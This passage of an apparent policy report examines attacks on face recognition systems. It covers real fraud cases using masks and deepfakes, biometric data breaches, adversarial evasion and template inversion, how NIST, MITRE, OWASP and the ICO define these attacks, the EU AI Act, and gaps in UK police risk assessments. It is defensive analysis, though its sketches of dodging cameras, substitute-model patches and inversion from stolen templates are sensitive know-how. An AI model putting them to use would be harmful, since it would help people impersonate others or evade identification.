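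Smaller frauds follow the same pattern. OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025) describes local government staff in Wenzhou who clocked in for absent colleagues by wearing printed masks of the colleagues' faces. Surveillance cameras recorded the staff doing this. The OECD marks its summary as AI-generated, so the details need checking, but the attack is simple and plausible.

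In the clearest recent case, Spanish police arrested a man in Murcia in 2026 and accused him of trying 38 times to pass a certificate provider's video identity checks in the names of more than 30 people, according to Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026). He allegedly wanted digital signatures to use for financial fraud. Software altered his face during the calls to match the photograph on a forged identity card, until it briefly failed and showed his real face. The police have not disclosed how many attempts succeeded, and it is unclear from the article whether software or a member of staff compared the faces.

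### Optimised inputs outside the laboratory

None of these frauds needed a computed pattern. The only one of the seven entries that used one is MITRE's own 2020 exercise against an unnamed commercial service. The testers had a valid account and learned from the service's responses which people it could identify. They trained a substitute model on public data, used it to compute a patch with expectation over transformations, and printed the patch. The service then made the misidentification they intended. This confirms that the transfer between models found in experiments can work against a deployed product and through a real camera. MITRE gives no success rate, and the service may have changed its model in the six years since.

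Criminals may leave such a method unused because simpler ones work, as a case from another field suggests. Researchers at Norton, the antivirus company, found altered brand logos in the logs of a commercial detector of phishing websites. The criminals appeared to have made simple changes to the logos by hand. These changes fooled the model that recognises brands by sight, though other parts of the detector still caught the sites. Against face checks, the easiest method that works has so far usually been a photograph, a mask or a face swap.

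Europol's *Biometric vulnerabilities* (2025), which draws on the research literature and talks with specialists, reaches a compatible judgement about attacks at the sensor. It concludes that most of the vulnerabilities academics report are still at the stage of laboratory testing, but adds that social media make it easy to obtain photographs for impersonation. The conclusion reflects what police and researchers knew in 2025, and a cheap tool could make sensor attacks more common, as face-swapping software has already done with injected video.

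The frauds also all involve impersonation or a false identity built around the attacker's own face, and none involves dodging. This is very weak evidence that people rarely dodge watchlists, because nobody would have noticed a successful dodger.

### Deepfakes in bank reports

The US Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN (2024), issued an alert on 13 November 2024 about the use of deepfakes in fraud against banks and their customers. Banks must report suspicious activity to the bureau, and reports that mentioned suspected deepfakes had increased beginning in 2023. Criminals had opened accounts using identities that investigators believed were produced with the help of generative AI, then used the accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds.

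The alert draws on reports from many banks rather than one vendor's customers, so it is good evidence that the problem exists. It is poor evidence about matchers, because the bureau does not give the number of reports, each report records a suspicion, and the schemes often involve a forged or altered identity document. If a bank's software compares a generated selfie with a generated licence photograph of the same invented person, the match is correct, as it was in the California case.

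FinCEN recommends live audio or video checks, among other defences. It accepts that criminals may be able to generate responses in real time, but expects inconsistencies to expose some of them, as the faulty face swap did in Murcia.

Other banking cases have weaker evidence. In Caixin Global's *The Heated Fight Against Facial Recognition Scams* (2022), a customer named Li says a caller posing as a police officer persuaded her in June 2021 to move money to a new account at the Bank of Communications. Scammers soon emptied the account. Li says face recognition was supposed to verify the transfer, but her description does not establish whether the fraudsters deceived the check or bypassed it. Disrupts' *Fintech built its front door around a face*, an article drafted by an AI assistant from an interview with a security company's founder, mentions a deepfake fraudster who opened 46 accounts at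 the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. This claim still needs to be confirmed with the bank or a court.

Large losses reported as deepfake fraud often do not involve biometric systems. US prosecutors accuse three men of stealing about $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026 by imitating chief executives and lawyers, sometimes with AI-generated voices and faces. Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud* notes that the scheme did not require breaking any biometric authentication. The callers deceived employees into sending the money. The sum is about 38 times the loss in California, so readers could learn almost nothing about face checks from a "deepfake fraud" total that includes it.

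### Breaches of biometric data

Inversion becomes possible when somebody obtains templates or a model, so the relevant incidents are thefts and leaks. The largest well-known theft was from the US Office of Personnel Management, which then held the background checks of government employees. The agency disclosed in 2015 that intruders had taken the fingerprints of 1.1 million people, and a few months later raised the figure to 5.6 million. Background checks use full fingerprint records, so the thieves probably got images, which would have made inversion unnecessary.

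In 2019, researchers working with the privacy software review site vpnMentor found an openly accessible database belonging to BioStar 2, an access control system from the Korean company Suprema. They reported that it held fingerprint data from more than a million people, along with face recognition data. They criticised the company for storing actual fingerprints instead of hashes, which could mean either images or templates. The exposure does not show that a criminal had copied the data.

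Clearview AI searches public photographs for police forces and other customers. A mistake in its settings allowed anyone to register for its private code repository, which contained copies of its applications and the keys to cloud storage with 70,000 video samples. The samples were recordings, not templates. An intruder might also have been able to use the applications to run pictures through the company's matcher, which is the kind of access the laboratory attacks depend on, though MITRE does not report that the researcher who gained access tried this.

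| Breach | What got out | Does an attacker need inversion? |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management, 2015 | Fingerprints, probably as images | Probably not |
| BioStar 2, 2019 | Fingerprint and face data, form unclear | Only if the data were templates |
| Clearview AI, 2020 | Access to video samples and applications | No |

Template inversion is well demonstrated in experiments, but none of these breaches led to a publicly confirmed case in which a criminal rebuilt a face or fingerprint from a stolen template and used it. The first 41 ATLAS case studies also include no template inversion and no recovery of a training face from a recognition model.

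How reassuring that is depends on who the victims are. Ordinary fraudsters hardly need inversion. The Shanghai pair, for example, bought their photographs. A thief who wants faces that are not public may have motives other than quick money. Investigators would also struggle to recognise the method afterwards, because a rebuilt face injected into a video call looks much like any other face swap. Europol also warns that data stolen from one system may help an attacker against another, in which case the second operator might never learn where the face came from.

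### Why incident counts mislead

Counts of known incidents leave out unreported cases. Banks have little to gain from announcing that a fake customer passed their checks, and US law keeps their suspicious activity reports confidential. Europol asks police forces to monitor and label biometric attacks, which suggests that they don't yet do so consistently. FinCEN asks banks to add a common key term to reports about deepfakes. This should make later counts more useful, but it will also raise them, because banks will now label cases they previously described in other words.

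The count also leaves out impersonations that nobody noticed, because the matcher records a successful one as an ordinary login. In Wenzhou the attendance records would have shown a full office, and only a separate camera revealed the masks. FinCEN found that banks often detect generated identity documents only when they recheck the documents used to open an account. Some do this after noticing suspicious activity, so an account that a fraudster uses sparingly could stay open for years. Even the Office of Personnel Management, which knew about its breach, at first counted only a fifth of the stolen fingerprints.

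Much of the public data on growth comes from companies that sell the defence. iProov reports a rise of 1,151% in injection attacks over a year, a figure repeated without a base number in Biometric Update's *AI deepfakes push biometric industry toward measurable assurance*, which reports on an iProov webinar. A vendor can count only the attacks it detects, so its count is

$$R=N\cdot a\cdot d,$$

where $N$ is the number of checks it handles, $a$ the share of those checks that are attacks, and $d$ the share of attacks that it detects. A rise of 1,151% multiplies $R$ by 12.51. Suppose that the vendor handled twice as many checks as the year before and that a better detector caught three times as large a share of the attacks. The attack rate $a$ would then have grown only by a factor of $12.51/6\approx2.1$. The rise could equally hide a larger one, if attackers had become harder to detect. Without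 $N$ and some estimate of $d$, a buyer cannot tell.

iProov also supplied the 2024 exercise in ATLAS. SecurityBrief quotes its chief scientific officer, Andrew Newell, on "an explosion in attack vectors" when MITRE published the case. The exercise is a legitimate demonstration, but it took place in a test that the vendor designed, and it adds nothing to the evidence on how often such attacks happen. Chris Allgrove, whose laboratory tests these products, argues in the Biometric Update article that somebody should challenge every vendor's claim. He was talking about accuracy figures, though the advice suits attack statistics equally well.

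Companies also count attacks differently. Until they agree on definitions, one may count every virtual camera as an attack while another counts only those that show somebody else's face. In September 2026, the identity-checking company Persona and the University at Buffalo published a taxonomy of selfie fraud meant to give the industry a common language (Singal, 2026, *Beyond ‘deepfake’*).

Public databases have a related problem, because they can list tests alongside real attacks. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents includes both the Wenzhou mask fraud and OECD's *Smart Locks' Facial Recognition Vulnerabilities Exposed in China* (2026), which describes a test of 30 smart lock models by consumer associations. The associations opened three face-recognition locks with photographs, but the test involved no actual break-in. A count of incidents based on the monitor's entries would therefore include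 the test as well as the fraud.

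## Threat catalogues, standards and legal duties

Incident records contain so few cases of inversion and evasion that an assessor usually needs another source for the list of threats. Several organisations publish catalogues of attacks on AI systems, and regulators and lawmakers have set out what they expect of the people who build and buy such systems. Most of these documents are non-binding guidance. They also use the same name for different attacks, so an assessor who copies an entry into a risk register may misidentify who the attack would harm.

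### What counts as evasion

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) catalogue attacks for NIST in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. They sort attacks on predictive models mainly by whether they violate the model's availability, its integrity or people's privacy. They define evasion, an integrity violation numbered NISTAML.022, as an attack that produces adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the model classifies them as the attacker wishes, often with changes too small for people to notice. NIST has flagged an error on the page of the report where the index of attack numbers begins, so anyone who cites a number should check for a correction.

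This definition fits the computed patterns of the laboratory studies, but some of the real cases that Vassilev and colleagues list under it are different. ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Vassilev and colleagues also mention a fraudster who wore wigs, apparently the man from the California benefits case. As in the frauds described earlier, the matcher may well have measured the likeness correctly.

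MITRE defines *Evade AI Model* broadly, covering both specially crafted data that a model misreads and deepfakes passed off as authentic data. The definition mentions biometric authentication as a target. A register row with this title could therefore refer to a face swap or to a pair of patterned spectacles. Criminals regularly use face swaps, whereas the evidence for the spectacles comes from experiments, so one likelihood rating cannot fit both and the assessor should split the row.

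*Attacks Against Face Recognition Systems* (Maple, Epiphaniou and Leyva, 2023), a briefing for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science, divides attacks into five groups by the part of the system under attack: presentation, template, model, hardware, and transmission and storage. Evasion belongs to the model group, but a printed adversarial sticker worn on the head appears under presentation, in the same entry as sunglasses and false beards. This division can help a risk register assign owners, since different people may look after the camera and the model. However, an assessor who reads only the model group will miss the wearable attacks.

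OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, lists evasion first in its *Machine Learning Security Top Ten* (2023), but calls it an "input manipulation attack".

### Conflicting meanings of model inversion

The catalogues differ more seriously on inversion. Vassilev and colleagues treat it as a form of data reconstruction, a privacy attack, and do not give it its own number. They write that inversion produces "class representatives", pictures that resemble those in the training set without reproducing them, which agrees with what Torp and colleagues found. Other reconstruction attacks recover actual training samples, in one case from the parameters of a binary classifier. A row entitled "data reconstruction" therefore covers both a likeness of a person and a copy of their photograph.

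MITRE defines *Invert AI Model* more narrowly, as reconstructing training data by exploiting the confidence scores that a model returns to queries. Read literally, this excludes attackers who steal a copy of the model file and those who see only the predicted names. Yet the label-only attack BREP-MI rebuilt recognisable faces from a CelebA classifier using only such names.

Neither the NIST nor the MITRE definition of model inversion covers inverting a stolen template. *Input Extraction*, a page by the US research organisation RAND, uses the term for inferring what users submitted to a model from what the model returned, and lists embeddings among the outputs that can leak. Templates are embeddings, so this definition covers template inversion. It does not cover recovering training faces, because RAND distinguishes input extraction from data extraction and limits it to what users provide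 when they use the model. NIST and MITRE therefore use "model inversion" for a harm to people in the training set, while RAND uses it for a harm to enrolled people.

In their template group, Maple and colleagues list an "inversion attack" that reverses the matching process to find templates the system accepts. In their model group, they list "inversion", which estimates the training data. The separation is useful, but the definitions are not safe to copy, because in the template entry they also write that reversing a template can reveal original training samples, and they call the reconstruction of training data "membership inference". Vassilev and colleagues, like most researchers, use that term for finding out whether a particular record was in the training set.

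The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives "model inversion" a further meaning in its toolkit for auditing AI systems. In the ICO's *Information security and integrity*, the attacker already knows some facts about a person in the training data and infers others, which Vassilev and colleagues call attribute inference. In a 2019 example from Binns and Paterson, an attacker who knew some demographic details of patients could infer their genetic markers from a model that predicts doses of a blood-thinning drug. By contrast, an attacker who wants a face from a classifier needs only the person's label. The toolkit covers faces in a separate item on biometric data. The ICO's guidance on biometrics discusses rebuilding a sample from a stored template, which it calls "reverse engineering".

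| Document | Where evasion belongs | What "model inversion" reveals | Does template inversion count as model inversion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST catalogue, Vassilev and colleagues | Integrity violations | A likeness of a person in the training set | No |
| ATLAS, MITRE | Its own entry, which includes deepfakes | Training data, through confidence scores | No |
| OWASP list | Input manipulation | Information extracted from the model | Unclear |
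| Turing briefing, Maple and colleagues | Model attacks, but a worn sticker is a presentation attack | Training data | No, it has an entry among template attacks |
| RAND | Not part of this entry | What users submitted | Yes |
| Audit toolkit, ICO | Privacy attacks, as "adversarial examples" | Further facts about people in the training set | No, other guidance calls it "reverse engineering" |

OWASP's example of model inversion adds to the confusion, because its attacker feeds pictures of people into a company's face matcher and learns their names and addresses. That is closer to an unauthorised search than to rebuilding a face. The simplest solution is for a register to leave out the catalogue term and record what the attacker steals and whose face the theft exposes.

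### Ratings that do not transfer to a register

Some catalogues rate attacks, but copying their ratings can mislead an assessor. The July 2026 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) gives each technique a maturity level. It rates model inversion "feasible", below "demonstrated" and "realized", which is a fair summary of the public evidence. But it lists inversion under a wider heading that covers all private information leaked through a model's query interface, and that heading is rated "realized". Another technique under the heading, copying a model by querying it, is also rated "realized". An assessor who looks up only the heading could conclude that criminals already use inversion.

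Maple and colleagues rate template attacks as low in severity, model attacks as medium, and transmission and storage attacks as high. By severity they mean the harm an attack can do to the face recognition system. A thief who copies templates and rebuilds faces may leave the system working, so "low" is reasonable on that definition. It would be badly wrong in a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which has to consider the harm to the people whose faces were stolen. Their ratings of attackers need similar care, because they describe insiders as particularly dangerous due to their access to internal systems, yet their table gives insiders low severity.

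The briefing also ranks attacks by how often they appear in research. Maple and colleagues searched 104 keywords, found about 22,000 records from 2018 to 2021, and narrowed these to 233 papers. Presentation attacks were the most frequent subject, and the briefing calls them the most persistent threat. The ranking reflects what researchers chose to study, so it doesn't show how likely each attack is. The review period also ended before most of the attacks that rebuild faces with ready-made portrait generators.

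Vassilev and colleagues give no ratings. They say they deliberately left out how organisations should decide about using AI systems given these attacks, and they do not recommend an acceptable level of risk because that depends on the use. Their taxonomy is voluntary and sets no legal standard.

An assessor should also check what a source means by "white-box". Vassilev and colleagues use the term only for attackers with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and call partial knowledge "gray-box". They would class someone who steals a vendor's extractor but not its training photographs as a gray-box attacker, while most of the face experiments would class the same person as white-box. Rating white-box attacks as very unlikely makes more sense under the stricter definition.

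The catalogue is more useful on treatments. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers defeated ten methods for detecting altered inputs in one study and 13 published defences in another, usually by designing the attack around the defence. They name three kinds of defence against evasion that have held up: adversarial training, randomised smoothing (classifying the input under random noise and taking the most likely answer) and formal verification, which proves properties of the network mathematically. All three reduce accuracy or require more computing time, and formal verification is hard to apply to large networks.

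They recommend differential privacy against the reconstruction of training data, but add that developers often choose weak settings to preserve accuracy. The 2020 US census release used $\varepsilon=19.61$. Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of an output, and at that setting the limit is a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, or about 330 million, which is hardly a guarantee on its own. Buyers whose vendor advertises differential privacy should ask for the value of $\varepsilon$ and what counts as a record.

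### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems (those who develop them or sell them under their own name) to make the systems resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against manipulation of training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err ("adversarial examples" or "model evasion"), and "confidentiality attacks or model flaws". The designed inputs clearly include the optimised patterns used in the laboratory studies.

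The Act's treatment of inversion is less clear, because it does not define confidentiality attacks. Recovering training faces from a model almost certainly counts as one. Template inversion begins with an ordinary security breach, the theft of a database, and the AI model only matters when the thief reconstructs a face. A provider could argue that Article 15's list of AI-specific measures does not cover it, though data protection law and the general duty of resilience would still be relevant.

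The Act also gives no method for judging whether a matcher is resilient enough. Article 15 sets no acceptable success rate for attacks. It directs the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, which suggests that lawmakers knew such methods were missing. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life and to judge the remaining risk acceptable, but it prescribes no scale for rating that risk. The standards on template protection, presentation attacks and injected video only partly fill this gap, and they are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

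#### Which matchers the Act covers

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. That entry excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, and the entry on border control makes a similar exception for checking travel documents. A street camera that checks passers-by against a watchlist is therefore high-risk, where the Act permits it, but phone unlocking, bank logins and passport gates normally are not.

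The Act's clause on model evasion mostly protects police and other camera operators from people who want to avoid recognition, since that is usually the main danger with a watchlist. It does little for bank customers, because the lawmakers treated verification more lightly, reasoning that it affects people's rights less than scanning large numbers of them without their involvement. That makes sense for the person in front of the camera, but it doesn't account for someone who steals stored templates. A bank's template database may hold millions of faces, and a face rebuilt from a template does the same harm whichever kind of system it came from.

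Some systems fall between these cases. An office entrance may compare whoever steps up to the camera with all employees. This is identification, but the people being identified actively take part. It is debatable whether this counts as remote identification, so a provider would need legal advice.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply, even to watchlists. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law entered into force on 27 July, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products. Until then, a buyer who wants evidence of resistance to evasion has to ask for it in the contract.

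### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart are already binding, and they apply to verification as well as identification. Article 32 requires organisations to protect personal data with appropriate security, and Article 35 requires them to complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before processing likely to put people at high risk. *How do we demonstrate our compliance with our data protection obligations?*, part of the ICO's guidance on biometrics, says that most biometric recognition systems meet this condition because they process sensitive data on a large scale or monitor public places. An organisation that decides it needs no DPIA must still consider the likelihood and impact of specific risks.

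The ICO's guidance shows how the regulator interprets the law, but it is not law. The ICO generally uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for what it expects in practice. It says organisations must complete a DPIA and should assess the likelihood and potential impact of two risks that follow from a breach of biometric data, which are linkage between databases and reverse engineering (its term for template inversion).

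This is the closest any of these documents comes to a register row for template inversion. The ICO names both ratings the row needs, explains why the impact may be severe and suggests treatments such as privacy-enhancing technologies, but it does not explain how to estimate the likelihood. It adds that reverse engineering could be easier if the thief also gets original samples that the organisation has kept. If a stolen database held templates for everyone and photographs for some, the thief could train an inversion network on the matched pairs, without access to the extractor, and apply it to the remaining templates.

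The same guidance treats false matches as statistical errors whose frequency organisations should monitor. It does not mention people who cause false matches deliberately. A DPIA based on this page alone would therefore record a false match rate but have no entry for evasion.

#### What the audit toolkit adds

Under a single control on security, the ICO's audit toolkit lists a thorough assessment of security risks in the DPIA and, separately, an assessment of risks specific to AI models, including model inversion. The natural way to combine the two is to assess inversion in the DPIA, though the toolkit does not expressly state this. The same control includes threat modelling and simulated attacks. Under a later control, organisations should enter the risks found in testing in a risk register and treat them as appropriate.

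For biometric data, the toolkit includes questions about how easily an attacker could probe the model and reconstruct a face, and whether users need to see confidence values. It also recommends limiting queries, watching for suspicious series of them, and avoiding overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely. In laboratory experiments, hiding confidence values and limiting queries slowed attackers without stopping them. Avoiding overfitting probably does little to protect faces, given Torp and colleagues' experiment with shuffled names. Binns and Paterson, writing for the ICO, had already warned that models that do not overfit can be vulnerable.

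The title of a control on privacy attacks lists adversarial examples alongside model inversion and membership inference, but the description of the risk does not mention them. Most of the measures listed there would not stop a person wearing spectacles patterned to fool the matcher, particularly if the attacker computed the pattern on a substitute model and never queried the real one. Binns and Paterson had earlier explained the concern more clearly, writing that adversarial examples may raise no data protection concern in themselves, but that tricking a matcher into taking one person for another calls the system's accuracy into question, especially where it makes important decisions about people. An assessor can use that reasoning to justify including impersonation by evasion in a DPIA.

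In 2019 Binns and Paterson asked readers how to assess these risks and control them proportionately. The ICO's toolkit and biometric guidance now give organisations more to check, but neither specifies what evidence would show whether inversion is likely for a given matcher.

#### Vendors and their customers

A buyer cannot carry out these assessments alone. Under the ICO's guidance, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the controller. It may only choose vendors that offer sufficient guarantees of data protection, and it must understand the supply chain behind the system. Binns and Paterson add that a vendor that hands over a whole model can no longer monitor queries to it, and that vendors and clients who are joint controllers need a joint risk assessment.

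They also point out that some models contain training data by design, so supplying the model means supplying personal data. They had simpler methods in mind, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, which store their training examples. The same reasoning might well apply to a face extractor delivered with its final training layer, because that layer contains average templates of the people in the training data. A buyer who receives such a file could be responsible for data about thousands of strangers.

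The contract also matters if a vendor uses its customers' enrolled faces for its own purposes, because the ICO regards the vendor as a controller for that use. If those purposes include training the next version of the matcher, the enrolled people are also in the training set, and the buyer's register needs a row for recovering training faces as well as one for stolen templates.

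## What published risk assessments record

Several British police forces publish the data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) they write before using live facial recognition. Cameras on a van or mast film passers-by, software compares their faces with a watchlist, and an officer checks each alert before anyone stops the person. Each DPIA scores risks in a table, so outsiders can check whether it includes inversion and evasion.

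Four assessments from 2026 can be compared. *Alliance Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Live Facial Recognition* (Galasso, 2026) covers vans for Devon and Cornwall Police and Dorset Police. *Facial Recognition* (Granger, 2026) covers Immigration Enforcement, a part of the Home Office that looks for people who return through British ports in breach of a deportation order. British Transport Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2026) covers a pilot on the railways. Hertfordshire Constabulary's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2026) covers a one-day trial in Watford on the day of a football match that the force considered high-risk.

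None of the four risk tables mentions inversion, impersonation, deliberate dodging or fake faces.

| | Galasso | Granger | British Transport Police | Hertfordshire Constabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2026 | February 2026 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Risks with a score | 11 | 21 | 22 | 17 |
| Before treatment | 4 to 12 out of 25 | 12 to 22 out of 25 | 18 High, 4 Medium | 7 High, 9 Medium, 1 Low |
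| After treatment | 1 to 4 | 10 to 15 | 19 Medium, 3 Low | 17 Low |
| Closest row to template theft | Lost USB stick; stolen van | Breach of biometric data; recoverable laptop data | Data security | Unlawful disclosure of the watchlist |
| Inversion | No | No | No | No |
| Impersonation | No | No | No | No |
| Deliberate dodging | No | No | No | No |
| Fake presentation | No | No | No | No |
| Where missed matches appear | Own row | With false alerts, as "misidentification" | Under inaccuracies in the algorithm | Under technical failure |

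### One risk, three scores

The scores are a poor basis for comparing the organisations because each calculates them differently. Galasso rates impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies them, so the theft of a van, with an impact of 4 and a likelihood of 2, scores 8. Granger also uses five levels for each, but gives a score of 16 to ten risks with the second-highest impact and the second-lowest likelihood. Two other risks with the same ratings score 12, and the assessment doesn't explain why. One of these two is the recovery of deleted data from the laptop that runs the matcher, which is relevant to template theft.

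British Transport Police rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and add the two ratings. A severe risk that is possible scores 5, which counts as High. If treatment makes it remote, it scores 4, which counts as Medium. A severe risk can therefore reach Low only if treatment also reduces the harm. Hertfordshire Constabulary uses similar scales but combines them inconsistently. It rates both a false alert and technical failure, which includes missed matches, as remote but severe, yet calls the first risk High and the second Medium.

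The three police assessments describe, in almost the same words, the risk that the matcher raises more false alerts for some groups of people. They also propose largely the same treatments, including testing by the supplier and checks on the watchlist. After treatment, this risk is rated 2 out of 25 in Galasso's table, Medium in British Transport Police's and Low in Hertfordshire Constabulary's. The difference comes from the scoring, so the ratings alone don't show that the railway system was more biased than the one in Watford.

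### Missed matches without a dodger

All four assessments include the risk that the system will fail to recognise somebody on the watchlist, but none mentions that the person might cause the failure on purpose. Galasso lists weather, lighting, street furniture, reflections and camera angle as possible causes, and the cause determines which treatments help.

Granger puts missed matches and false alerts in one row and lowers its score from 16 to 12. The treatments are an approved matcher, an officer who reviews each alert, and identity checks against fingerprints and immigration records. The last two only begin after the system raises an alert, so they don't help when the matcher misses someone. There would have been little reason to lower the score for missed matches if they had been in their own row.

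Galasso proposes a more relevant treatment, in which officers and staff on a separate "blue watchlist" walk through the crowd while operators check whether the system recognises them. British Transport Police plan the same test at the start of deployments. This is a sensible way to find a badly placed camera, and it gives a rough false non-match rate for that location. But the volunteers aren't trying to hide, so the result doesn't show how well the system recognises someone who is. A force could easily extend the test by asking some volunteers to wear caps and glasses or look at the ground.

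After this treatment, Galasso lowers the likelihood of a missed match from 2 to 1 and its impact from 4 to 2. The test can make a missed match less likely, but a violent suspect who gets past the cameras is as dangerous as before. If the impact had stayed at 4, the final score would be 4 instead of 2.

Experience after deployment won't correct the omission either. Galasso and British Transport Police plan to publish the size of the watchlist, the number of faces scanned, and the numbers of true and false alerts. Someone who successfully dodges a match is counted only as another scanned face, so the forces could run hundreds of deployments without seeing any sign of dodging.

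#### Easier ways to avoid the camera

People on a watchlist often have a strong reason to avoid recognition, and experiments with face paint and phone screens suggest that some could succeed. Most don't need such methods, because the forces announce deployments on their websites and put up signs. British Transport Police promise clearly signposted alternative routes so that passengers can avoid the cameras without inconvenience, and a wanted person can take these routes too. According to Hertfordshire Constabulary, the software processes only faces of sufficient quality, which depends on the crowd, movement, lighting and the angle of the face. Someone who stays in view but keeps their head down may therefore never produce a usable template.

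This is a good reason to leave computed patterns out of an assessment for a railway station, but a weaker one for leaving out dodging altogether. A force that knows how easily people can avoid the cameras should still record this as a limit on the system's effectiveness.

The case for including evasion in the risk register is stronger at ports. Granger describes cameras aimed at foot passengers and plans to extend them to the arrivals hall and vehicle lanes. Passengers who have just disembarked probably have little choice of route. Some people on the watchlist have been deported and can face up to five years in prison for returning, so they have more to gain from a disguise than a shoplifter in a town centre does. The assessment also says that some people already use these routes to get around immigration controls.

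### Watchlists that already contain photographs

The missing row for template inversion matters less. To prepare a deployment, staff copy the watchlist to an encrypted USB stick and load it into the system, which then creates the templates. Hertfordshire Constabulary says the stick holds a data file and the matching photographs, so a thief who got past the encryption would already have the faces without rebuilding them. The same would be true of a thief who obtained alert records, because the system stores each template with pictures of the person.

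The existing rows on theft and loss therefore cover most of the harm. Granger scores a breach of biometric and immigration data at 16, and at 12 after encryption, restricted access and daily deletion. Galasso lowers the score for losing the USB stick from 12 to 4. Adding "inversion" to either row would probably not change its treatment or score. British Transport Police also note that a leak could reveal that somebody was on a watchlist, a harm that inversion wouldn't add to.

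Galasso argues that someone who stole the van would find no watchlist, because staff delete it after each deployment, and no route into the police network, because the system is not connected to it. The system also requires a username and password. But the van still holds the matcher. A thief who got past the login could test disguises on the real software with no limit on attempts, or copy the extractor and compute a pattern with full knowledge of it. Either attack would be difficult, and the incident records described earlier contain no known case. The software is useful to an attacker even without a watchlist, so the row should mention it.

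Such a copy would be useful against more than one force. Immigration Enforcement, British Transport Police, South Wales Police, Gwent Police and the Hertfordshire trial all use matchers from NEC. If they run the same version, a pattern that fools one would probably fool the others. Four separate risk tables have no place to record this shared weakness, which somebody would have to assess nationally.

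#### How long the data last

Quick deletion is the main protection for people who walk past the cameras. All four assessments state that the system deletes a face immediately if it does not match, so there is no template of that person to steal later. The usual retention limit for alerts and watchlists is 24 hours.

Galasso limits retention to 24 hours in most places, but two passages allow up to 31 days for the pictures and templates from possible matches, including false ones. A wrongly matched person could therefore have a template on file for a month. Deletion may also be incomplete. Granger lists the risk that someone could recover deleted data from the police laptop without a forensic wipe, which overwrites the storage so that nothing remains. The treatments are disk encryption, deletion within 24 hours and a ban on keeping raw video. Encryption helps, but prompt deletion doesn't prevent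 the recovery of deleted data.

Other police systems keep faces for much longer. South Wales Police and Gwent Police's *Retrospective Facial Recognition* (2025) describes a system that compares pictures from crime scenes or CCTV with about 676,000 images, 338 times the largest watchlist that Galasso expects. The forces do not delete these images after a day, so the argument about quick deletion in live systems does not apply. Inversion would matter in this system if the forces stored or shared the templates separately from the photographs.

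### Why the rows may be missing

A DPIA assesses risks to people's rights, and an organisation may assess attacks on the software elsewhere. The two forces' data protection officers advised on Galasso's assessment that a DPIA does not give security approval, and recommended contacting the information assurance team separately. Granger includes a short security checklist, which confirms that staff read the guidance or consulted the Home Office's security teams. The assessment also lists usability, performance, function and accessibility tests before live use. None of these involves an attacker, but a security team could have run its own tests.

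This explains the missing rows for inversion and stolen software fairly well. It is less convincing for dodging, because all four organisations already treat missed matches as a matter for the DPIA, and a disguise seems to belong in the table as much as bad weather does.

Separating the DPIA from the information security assessment is also a choice. For searches of stored pictures, South Wales Police and Gwent Police use a single form that combines the two and name a security adviser alongside the data protection adviser, so the two specialists at least work on the same document. Their *Operator Initiated Facial Recognition* (2024) uses the same form for a pilot in which an officer photographs a person who cannot or will not give their name.

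#### Withheld details

Some of the analysis may exist but remain unpublished. Granger states that Immigration Enforcement has a separate project risk register, which feeds into the directorate's wider risk management, and that it intends to publish a redacted version of the DPIA. An editor could have removed a row about attacks, though the one visible gap in the numbering is not evidence of this. The first table skips risk 21, but the second lists its treatment, a promise to update the DPIA before routine use. The missing risk was therefore probably about expanding the project, not about an attack.

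Secrecy is a good reason for a risk assessment to withhold test results or a list of disguises that work, but a poor reason to omit any mention of dodging. British Transport Police publish the name of their matcher and its threshold of 0.64, and both details are more useful to an attacker than a statement that people may try to hide their faces.

#### An officer checks every alert

Human review best explains the lack of rows on impersonation and fake presentations. Few people would want to impersonate someone on a watchlist, because they would be mistaken for a wanted person. Someone could do it to distract the police, but an officer would compare the pictures and could then look at the person's face. Galasso requires a trained operator to compare the two faces and record a reason before anyone approaches the person. A printed mask might fool the matcher, but it would be unlikely to fool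 an officer standing next to the wearer. Both threats are therefore minor for live facial recognition but would be serious for a bank.

The same check does not protect against dodging. Hertfordshire's way of handling technical failure could make dodging easier, because an engineer may adjust the system to keep the false alert rate below 0.1%, possibly by raising the threshold.

#### Borrowed text

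Forces also copy from one another. Large parts of the three police assessments use the same wording, including several rows of the risk tables. Hertfordshire Constabulary describes the system as improving "the MPS's chances" of finding people, meaning London's Metropolitan Police. In British Transport Police's final table, a fragment about likelihood and supplier testing interrupts a sentence about bias, apparently pasted from another document. Copying is a reasonable way for small forces to use the experience of larger ones, but if nobody thought of dodging when writing the original, every copy will omit it too. Its absence from all three assessments is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than three.

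Time pressure may add to this. Hertfordshire Constabulary gives 23 July 2026 as the date of sign-off and 25 July as the date of the trial. In December 2025, staff had already circulated documents that included a DPIA, so there was an earlier chance to comment, but two days was very little time to discover a new technical threat and test for it.

### How much an absence proves

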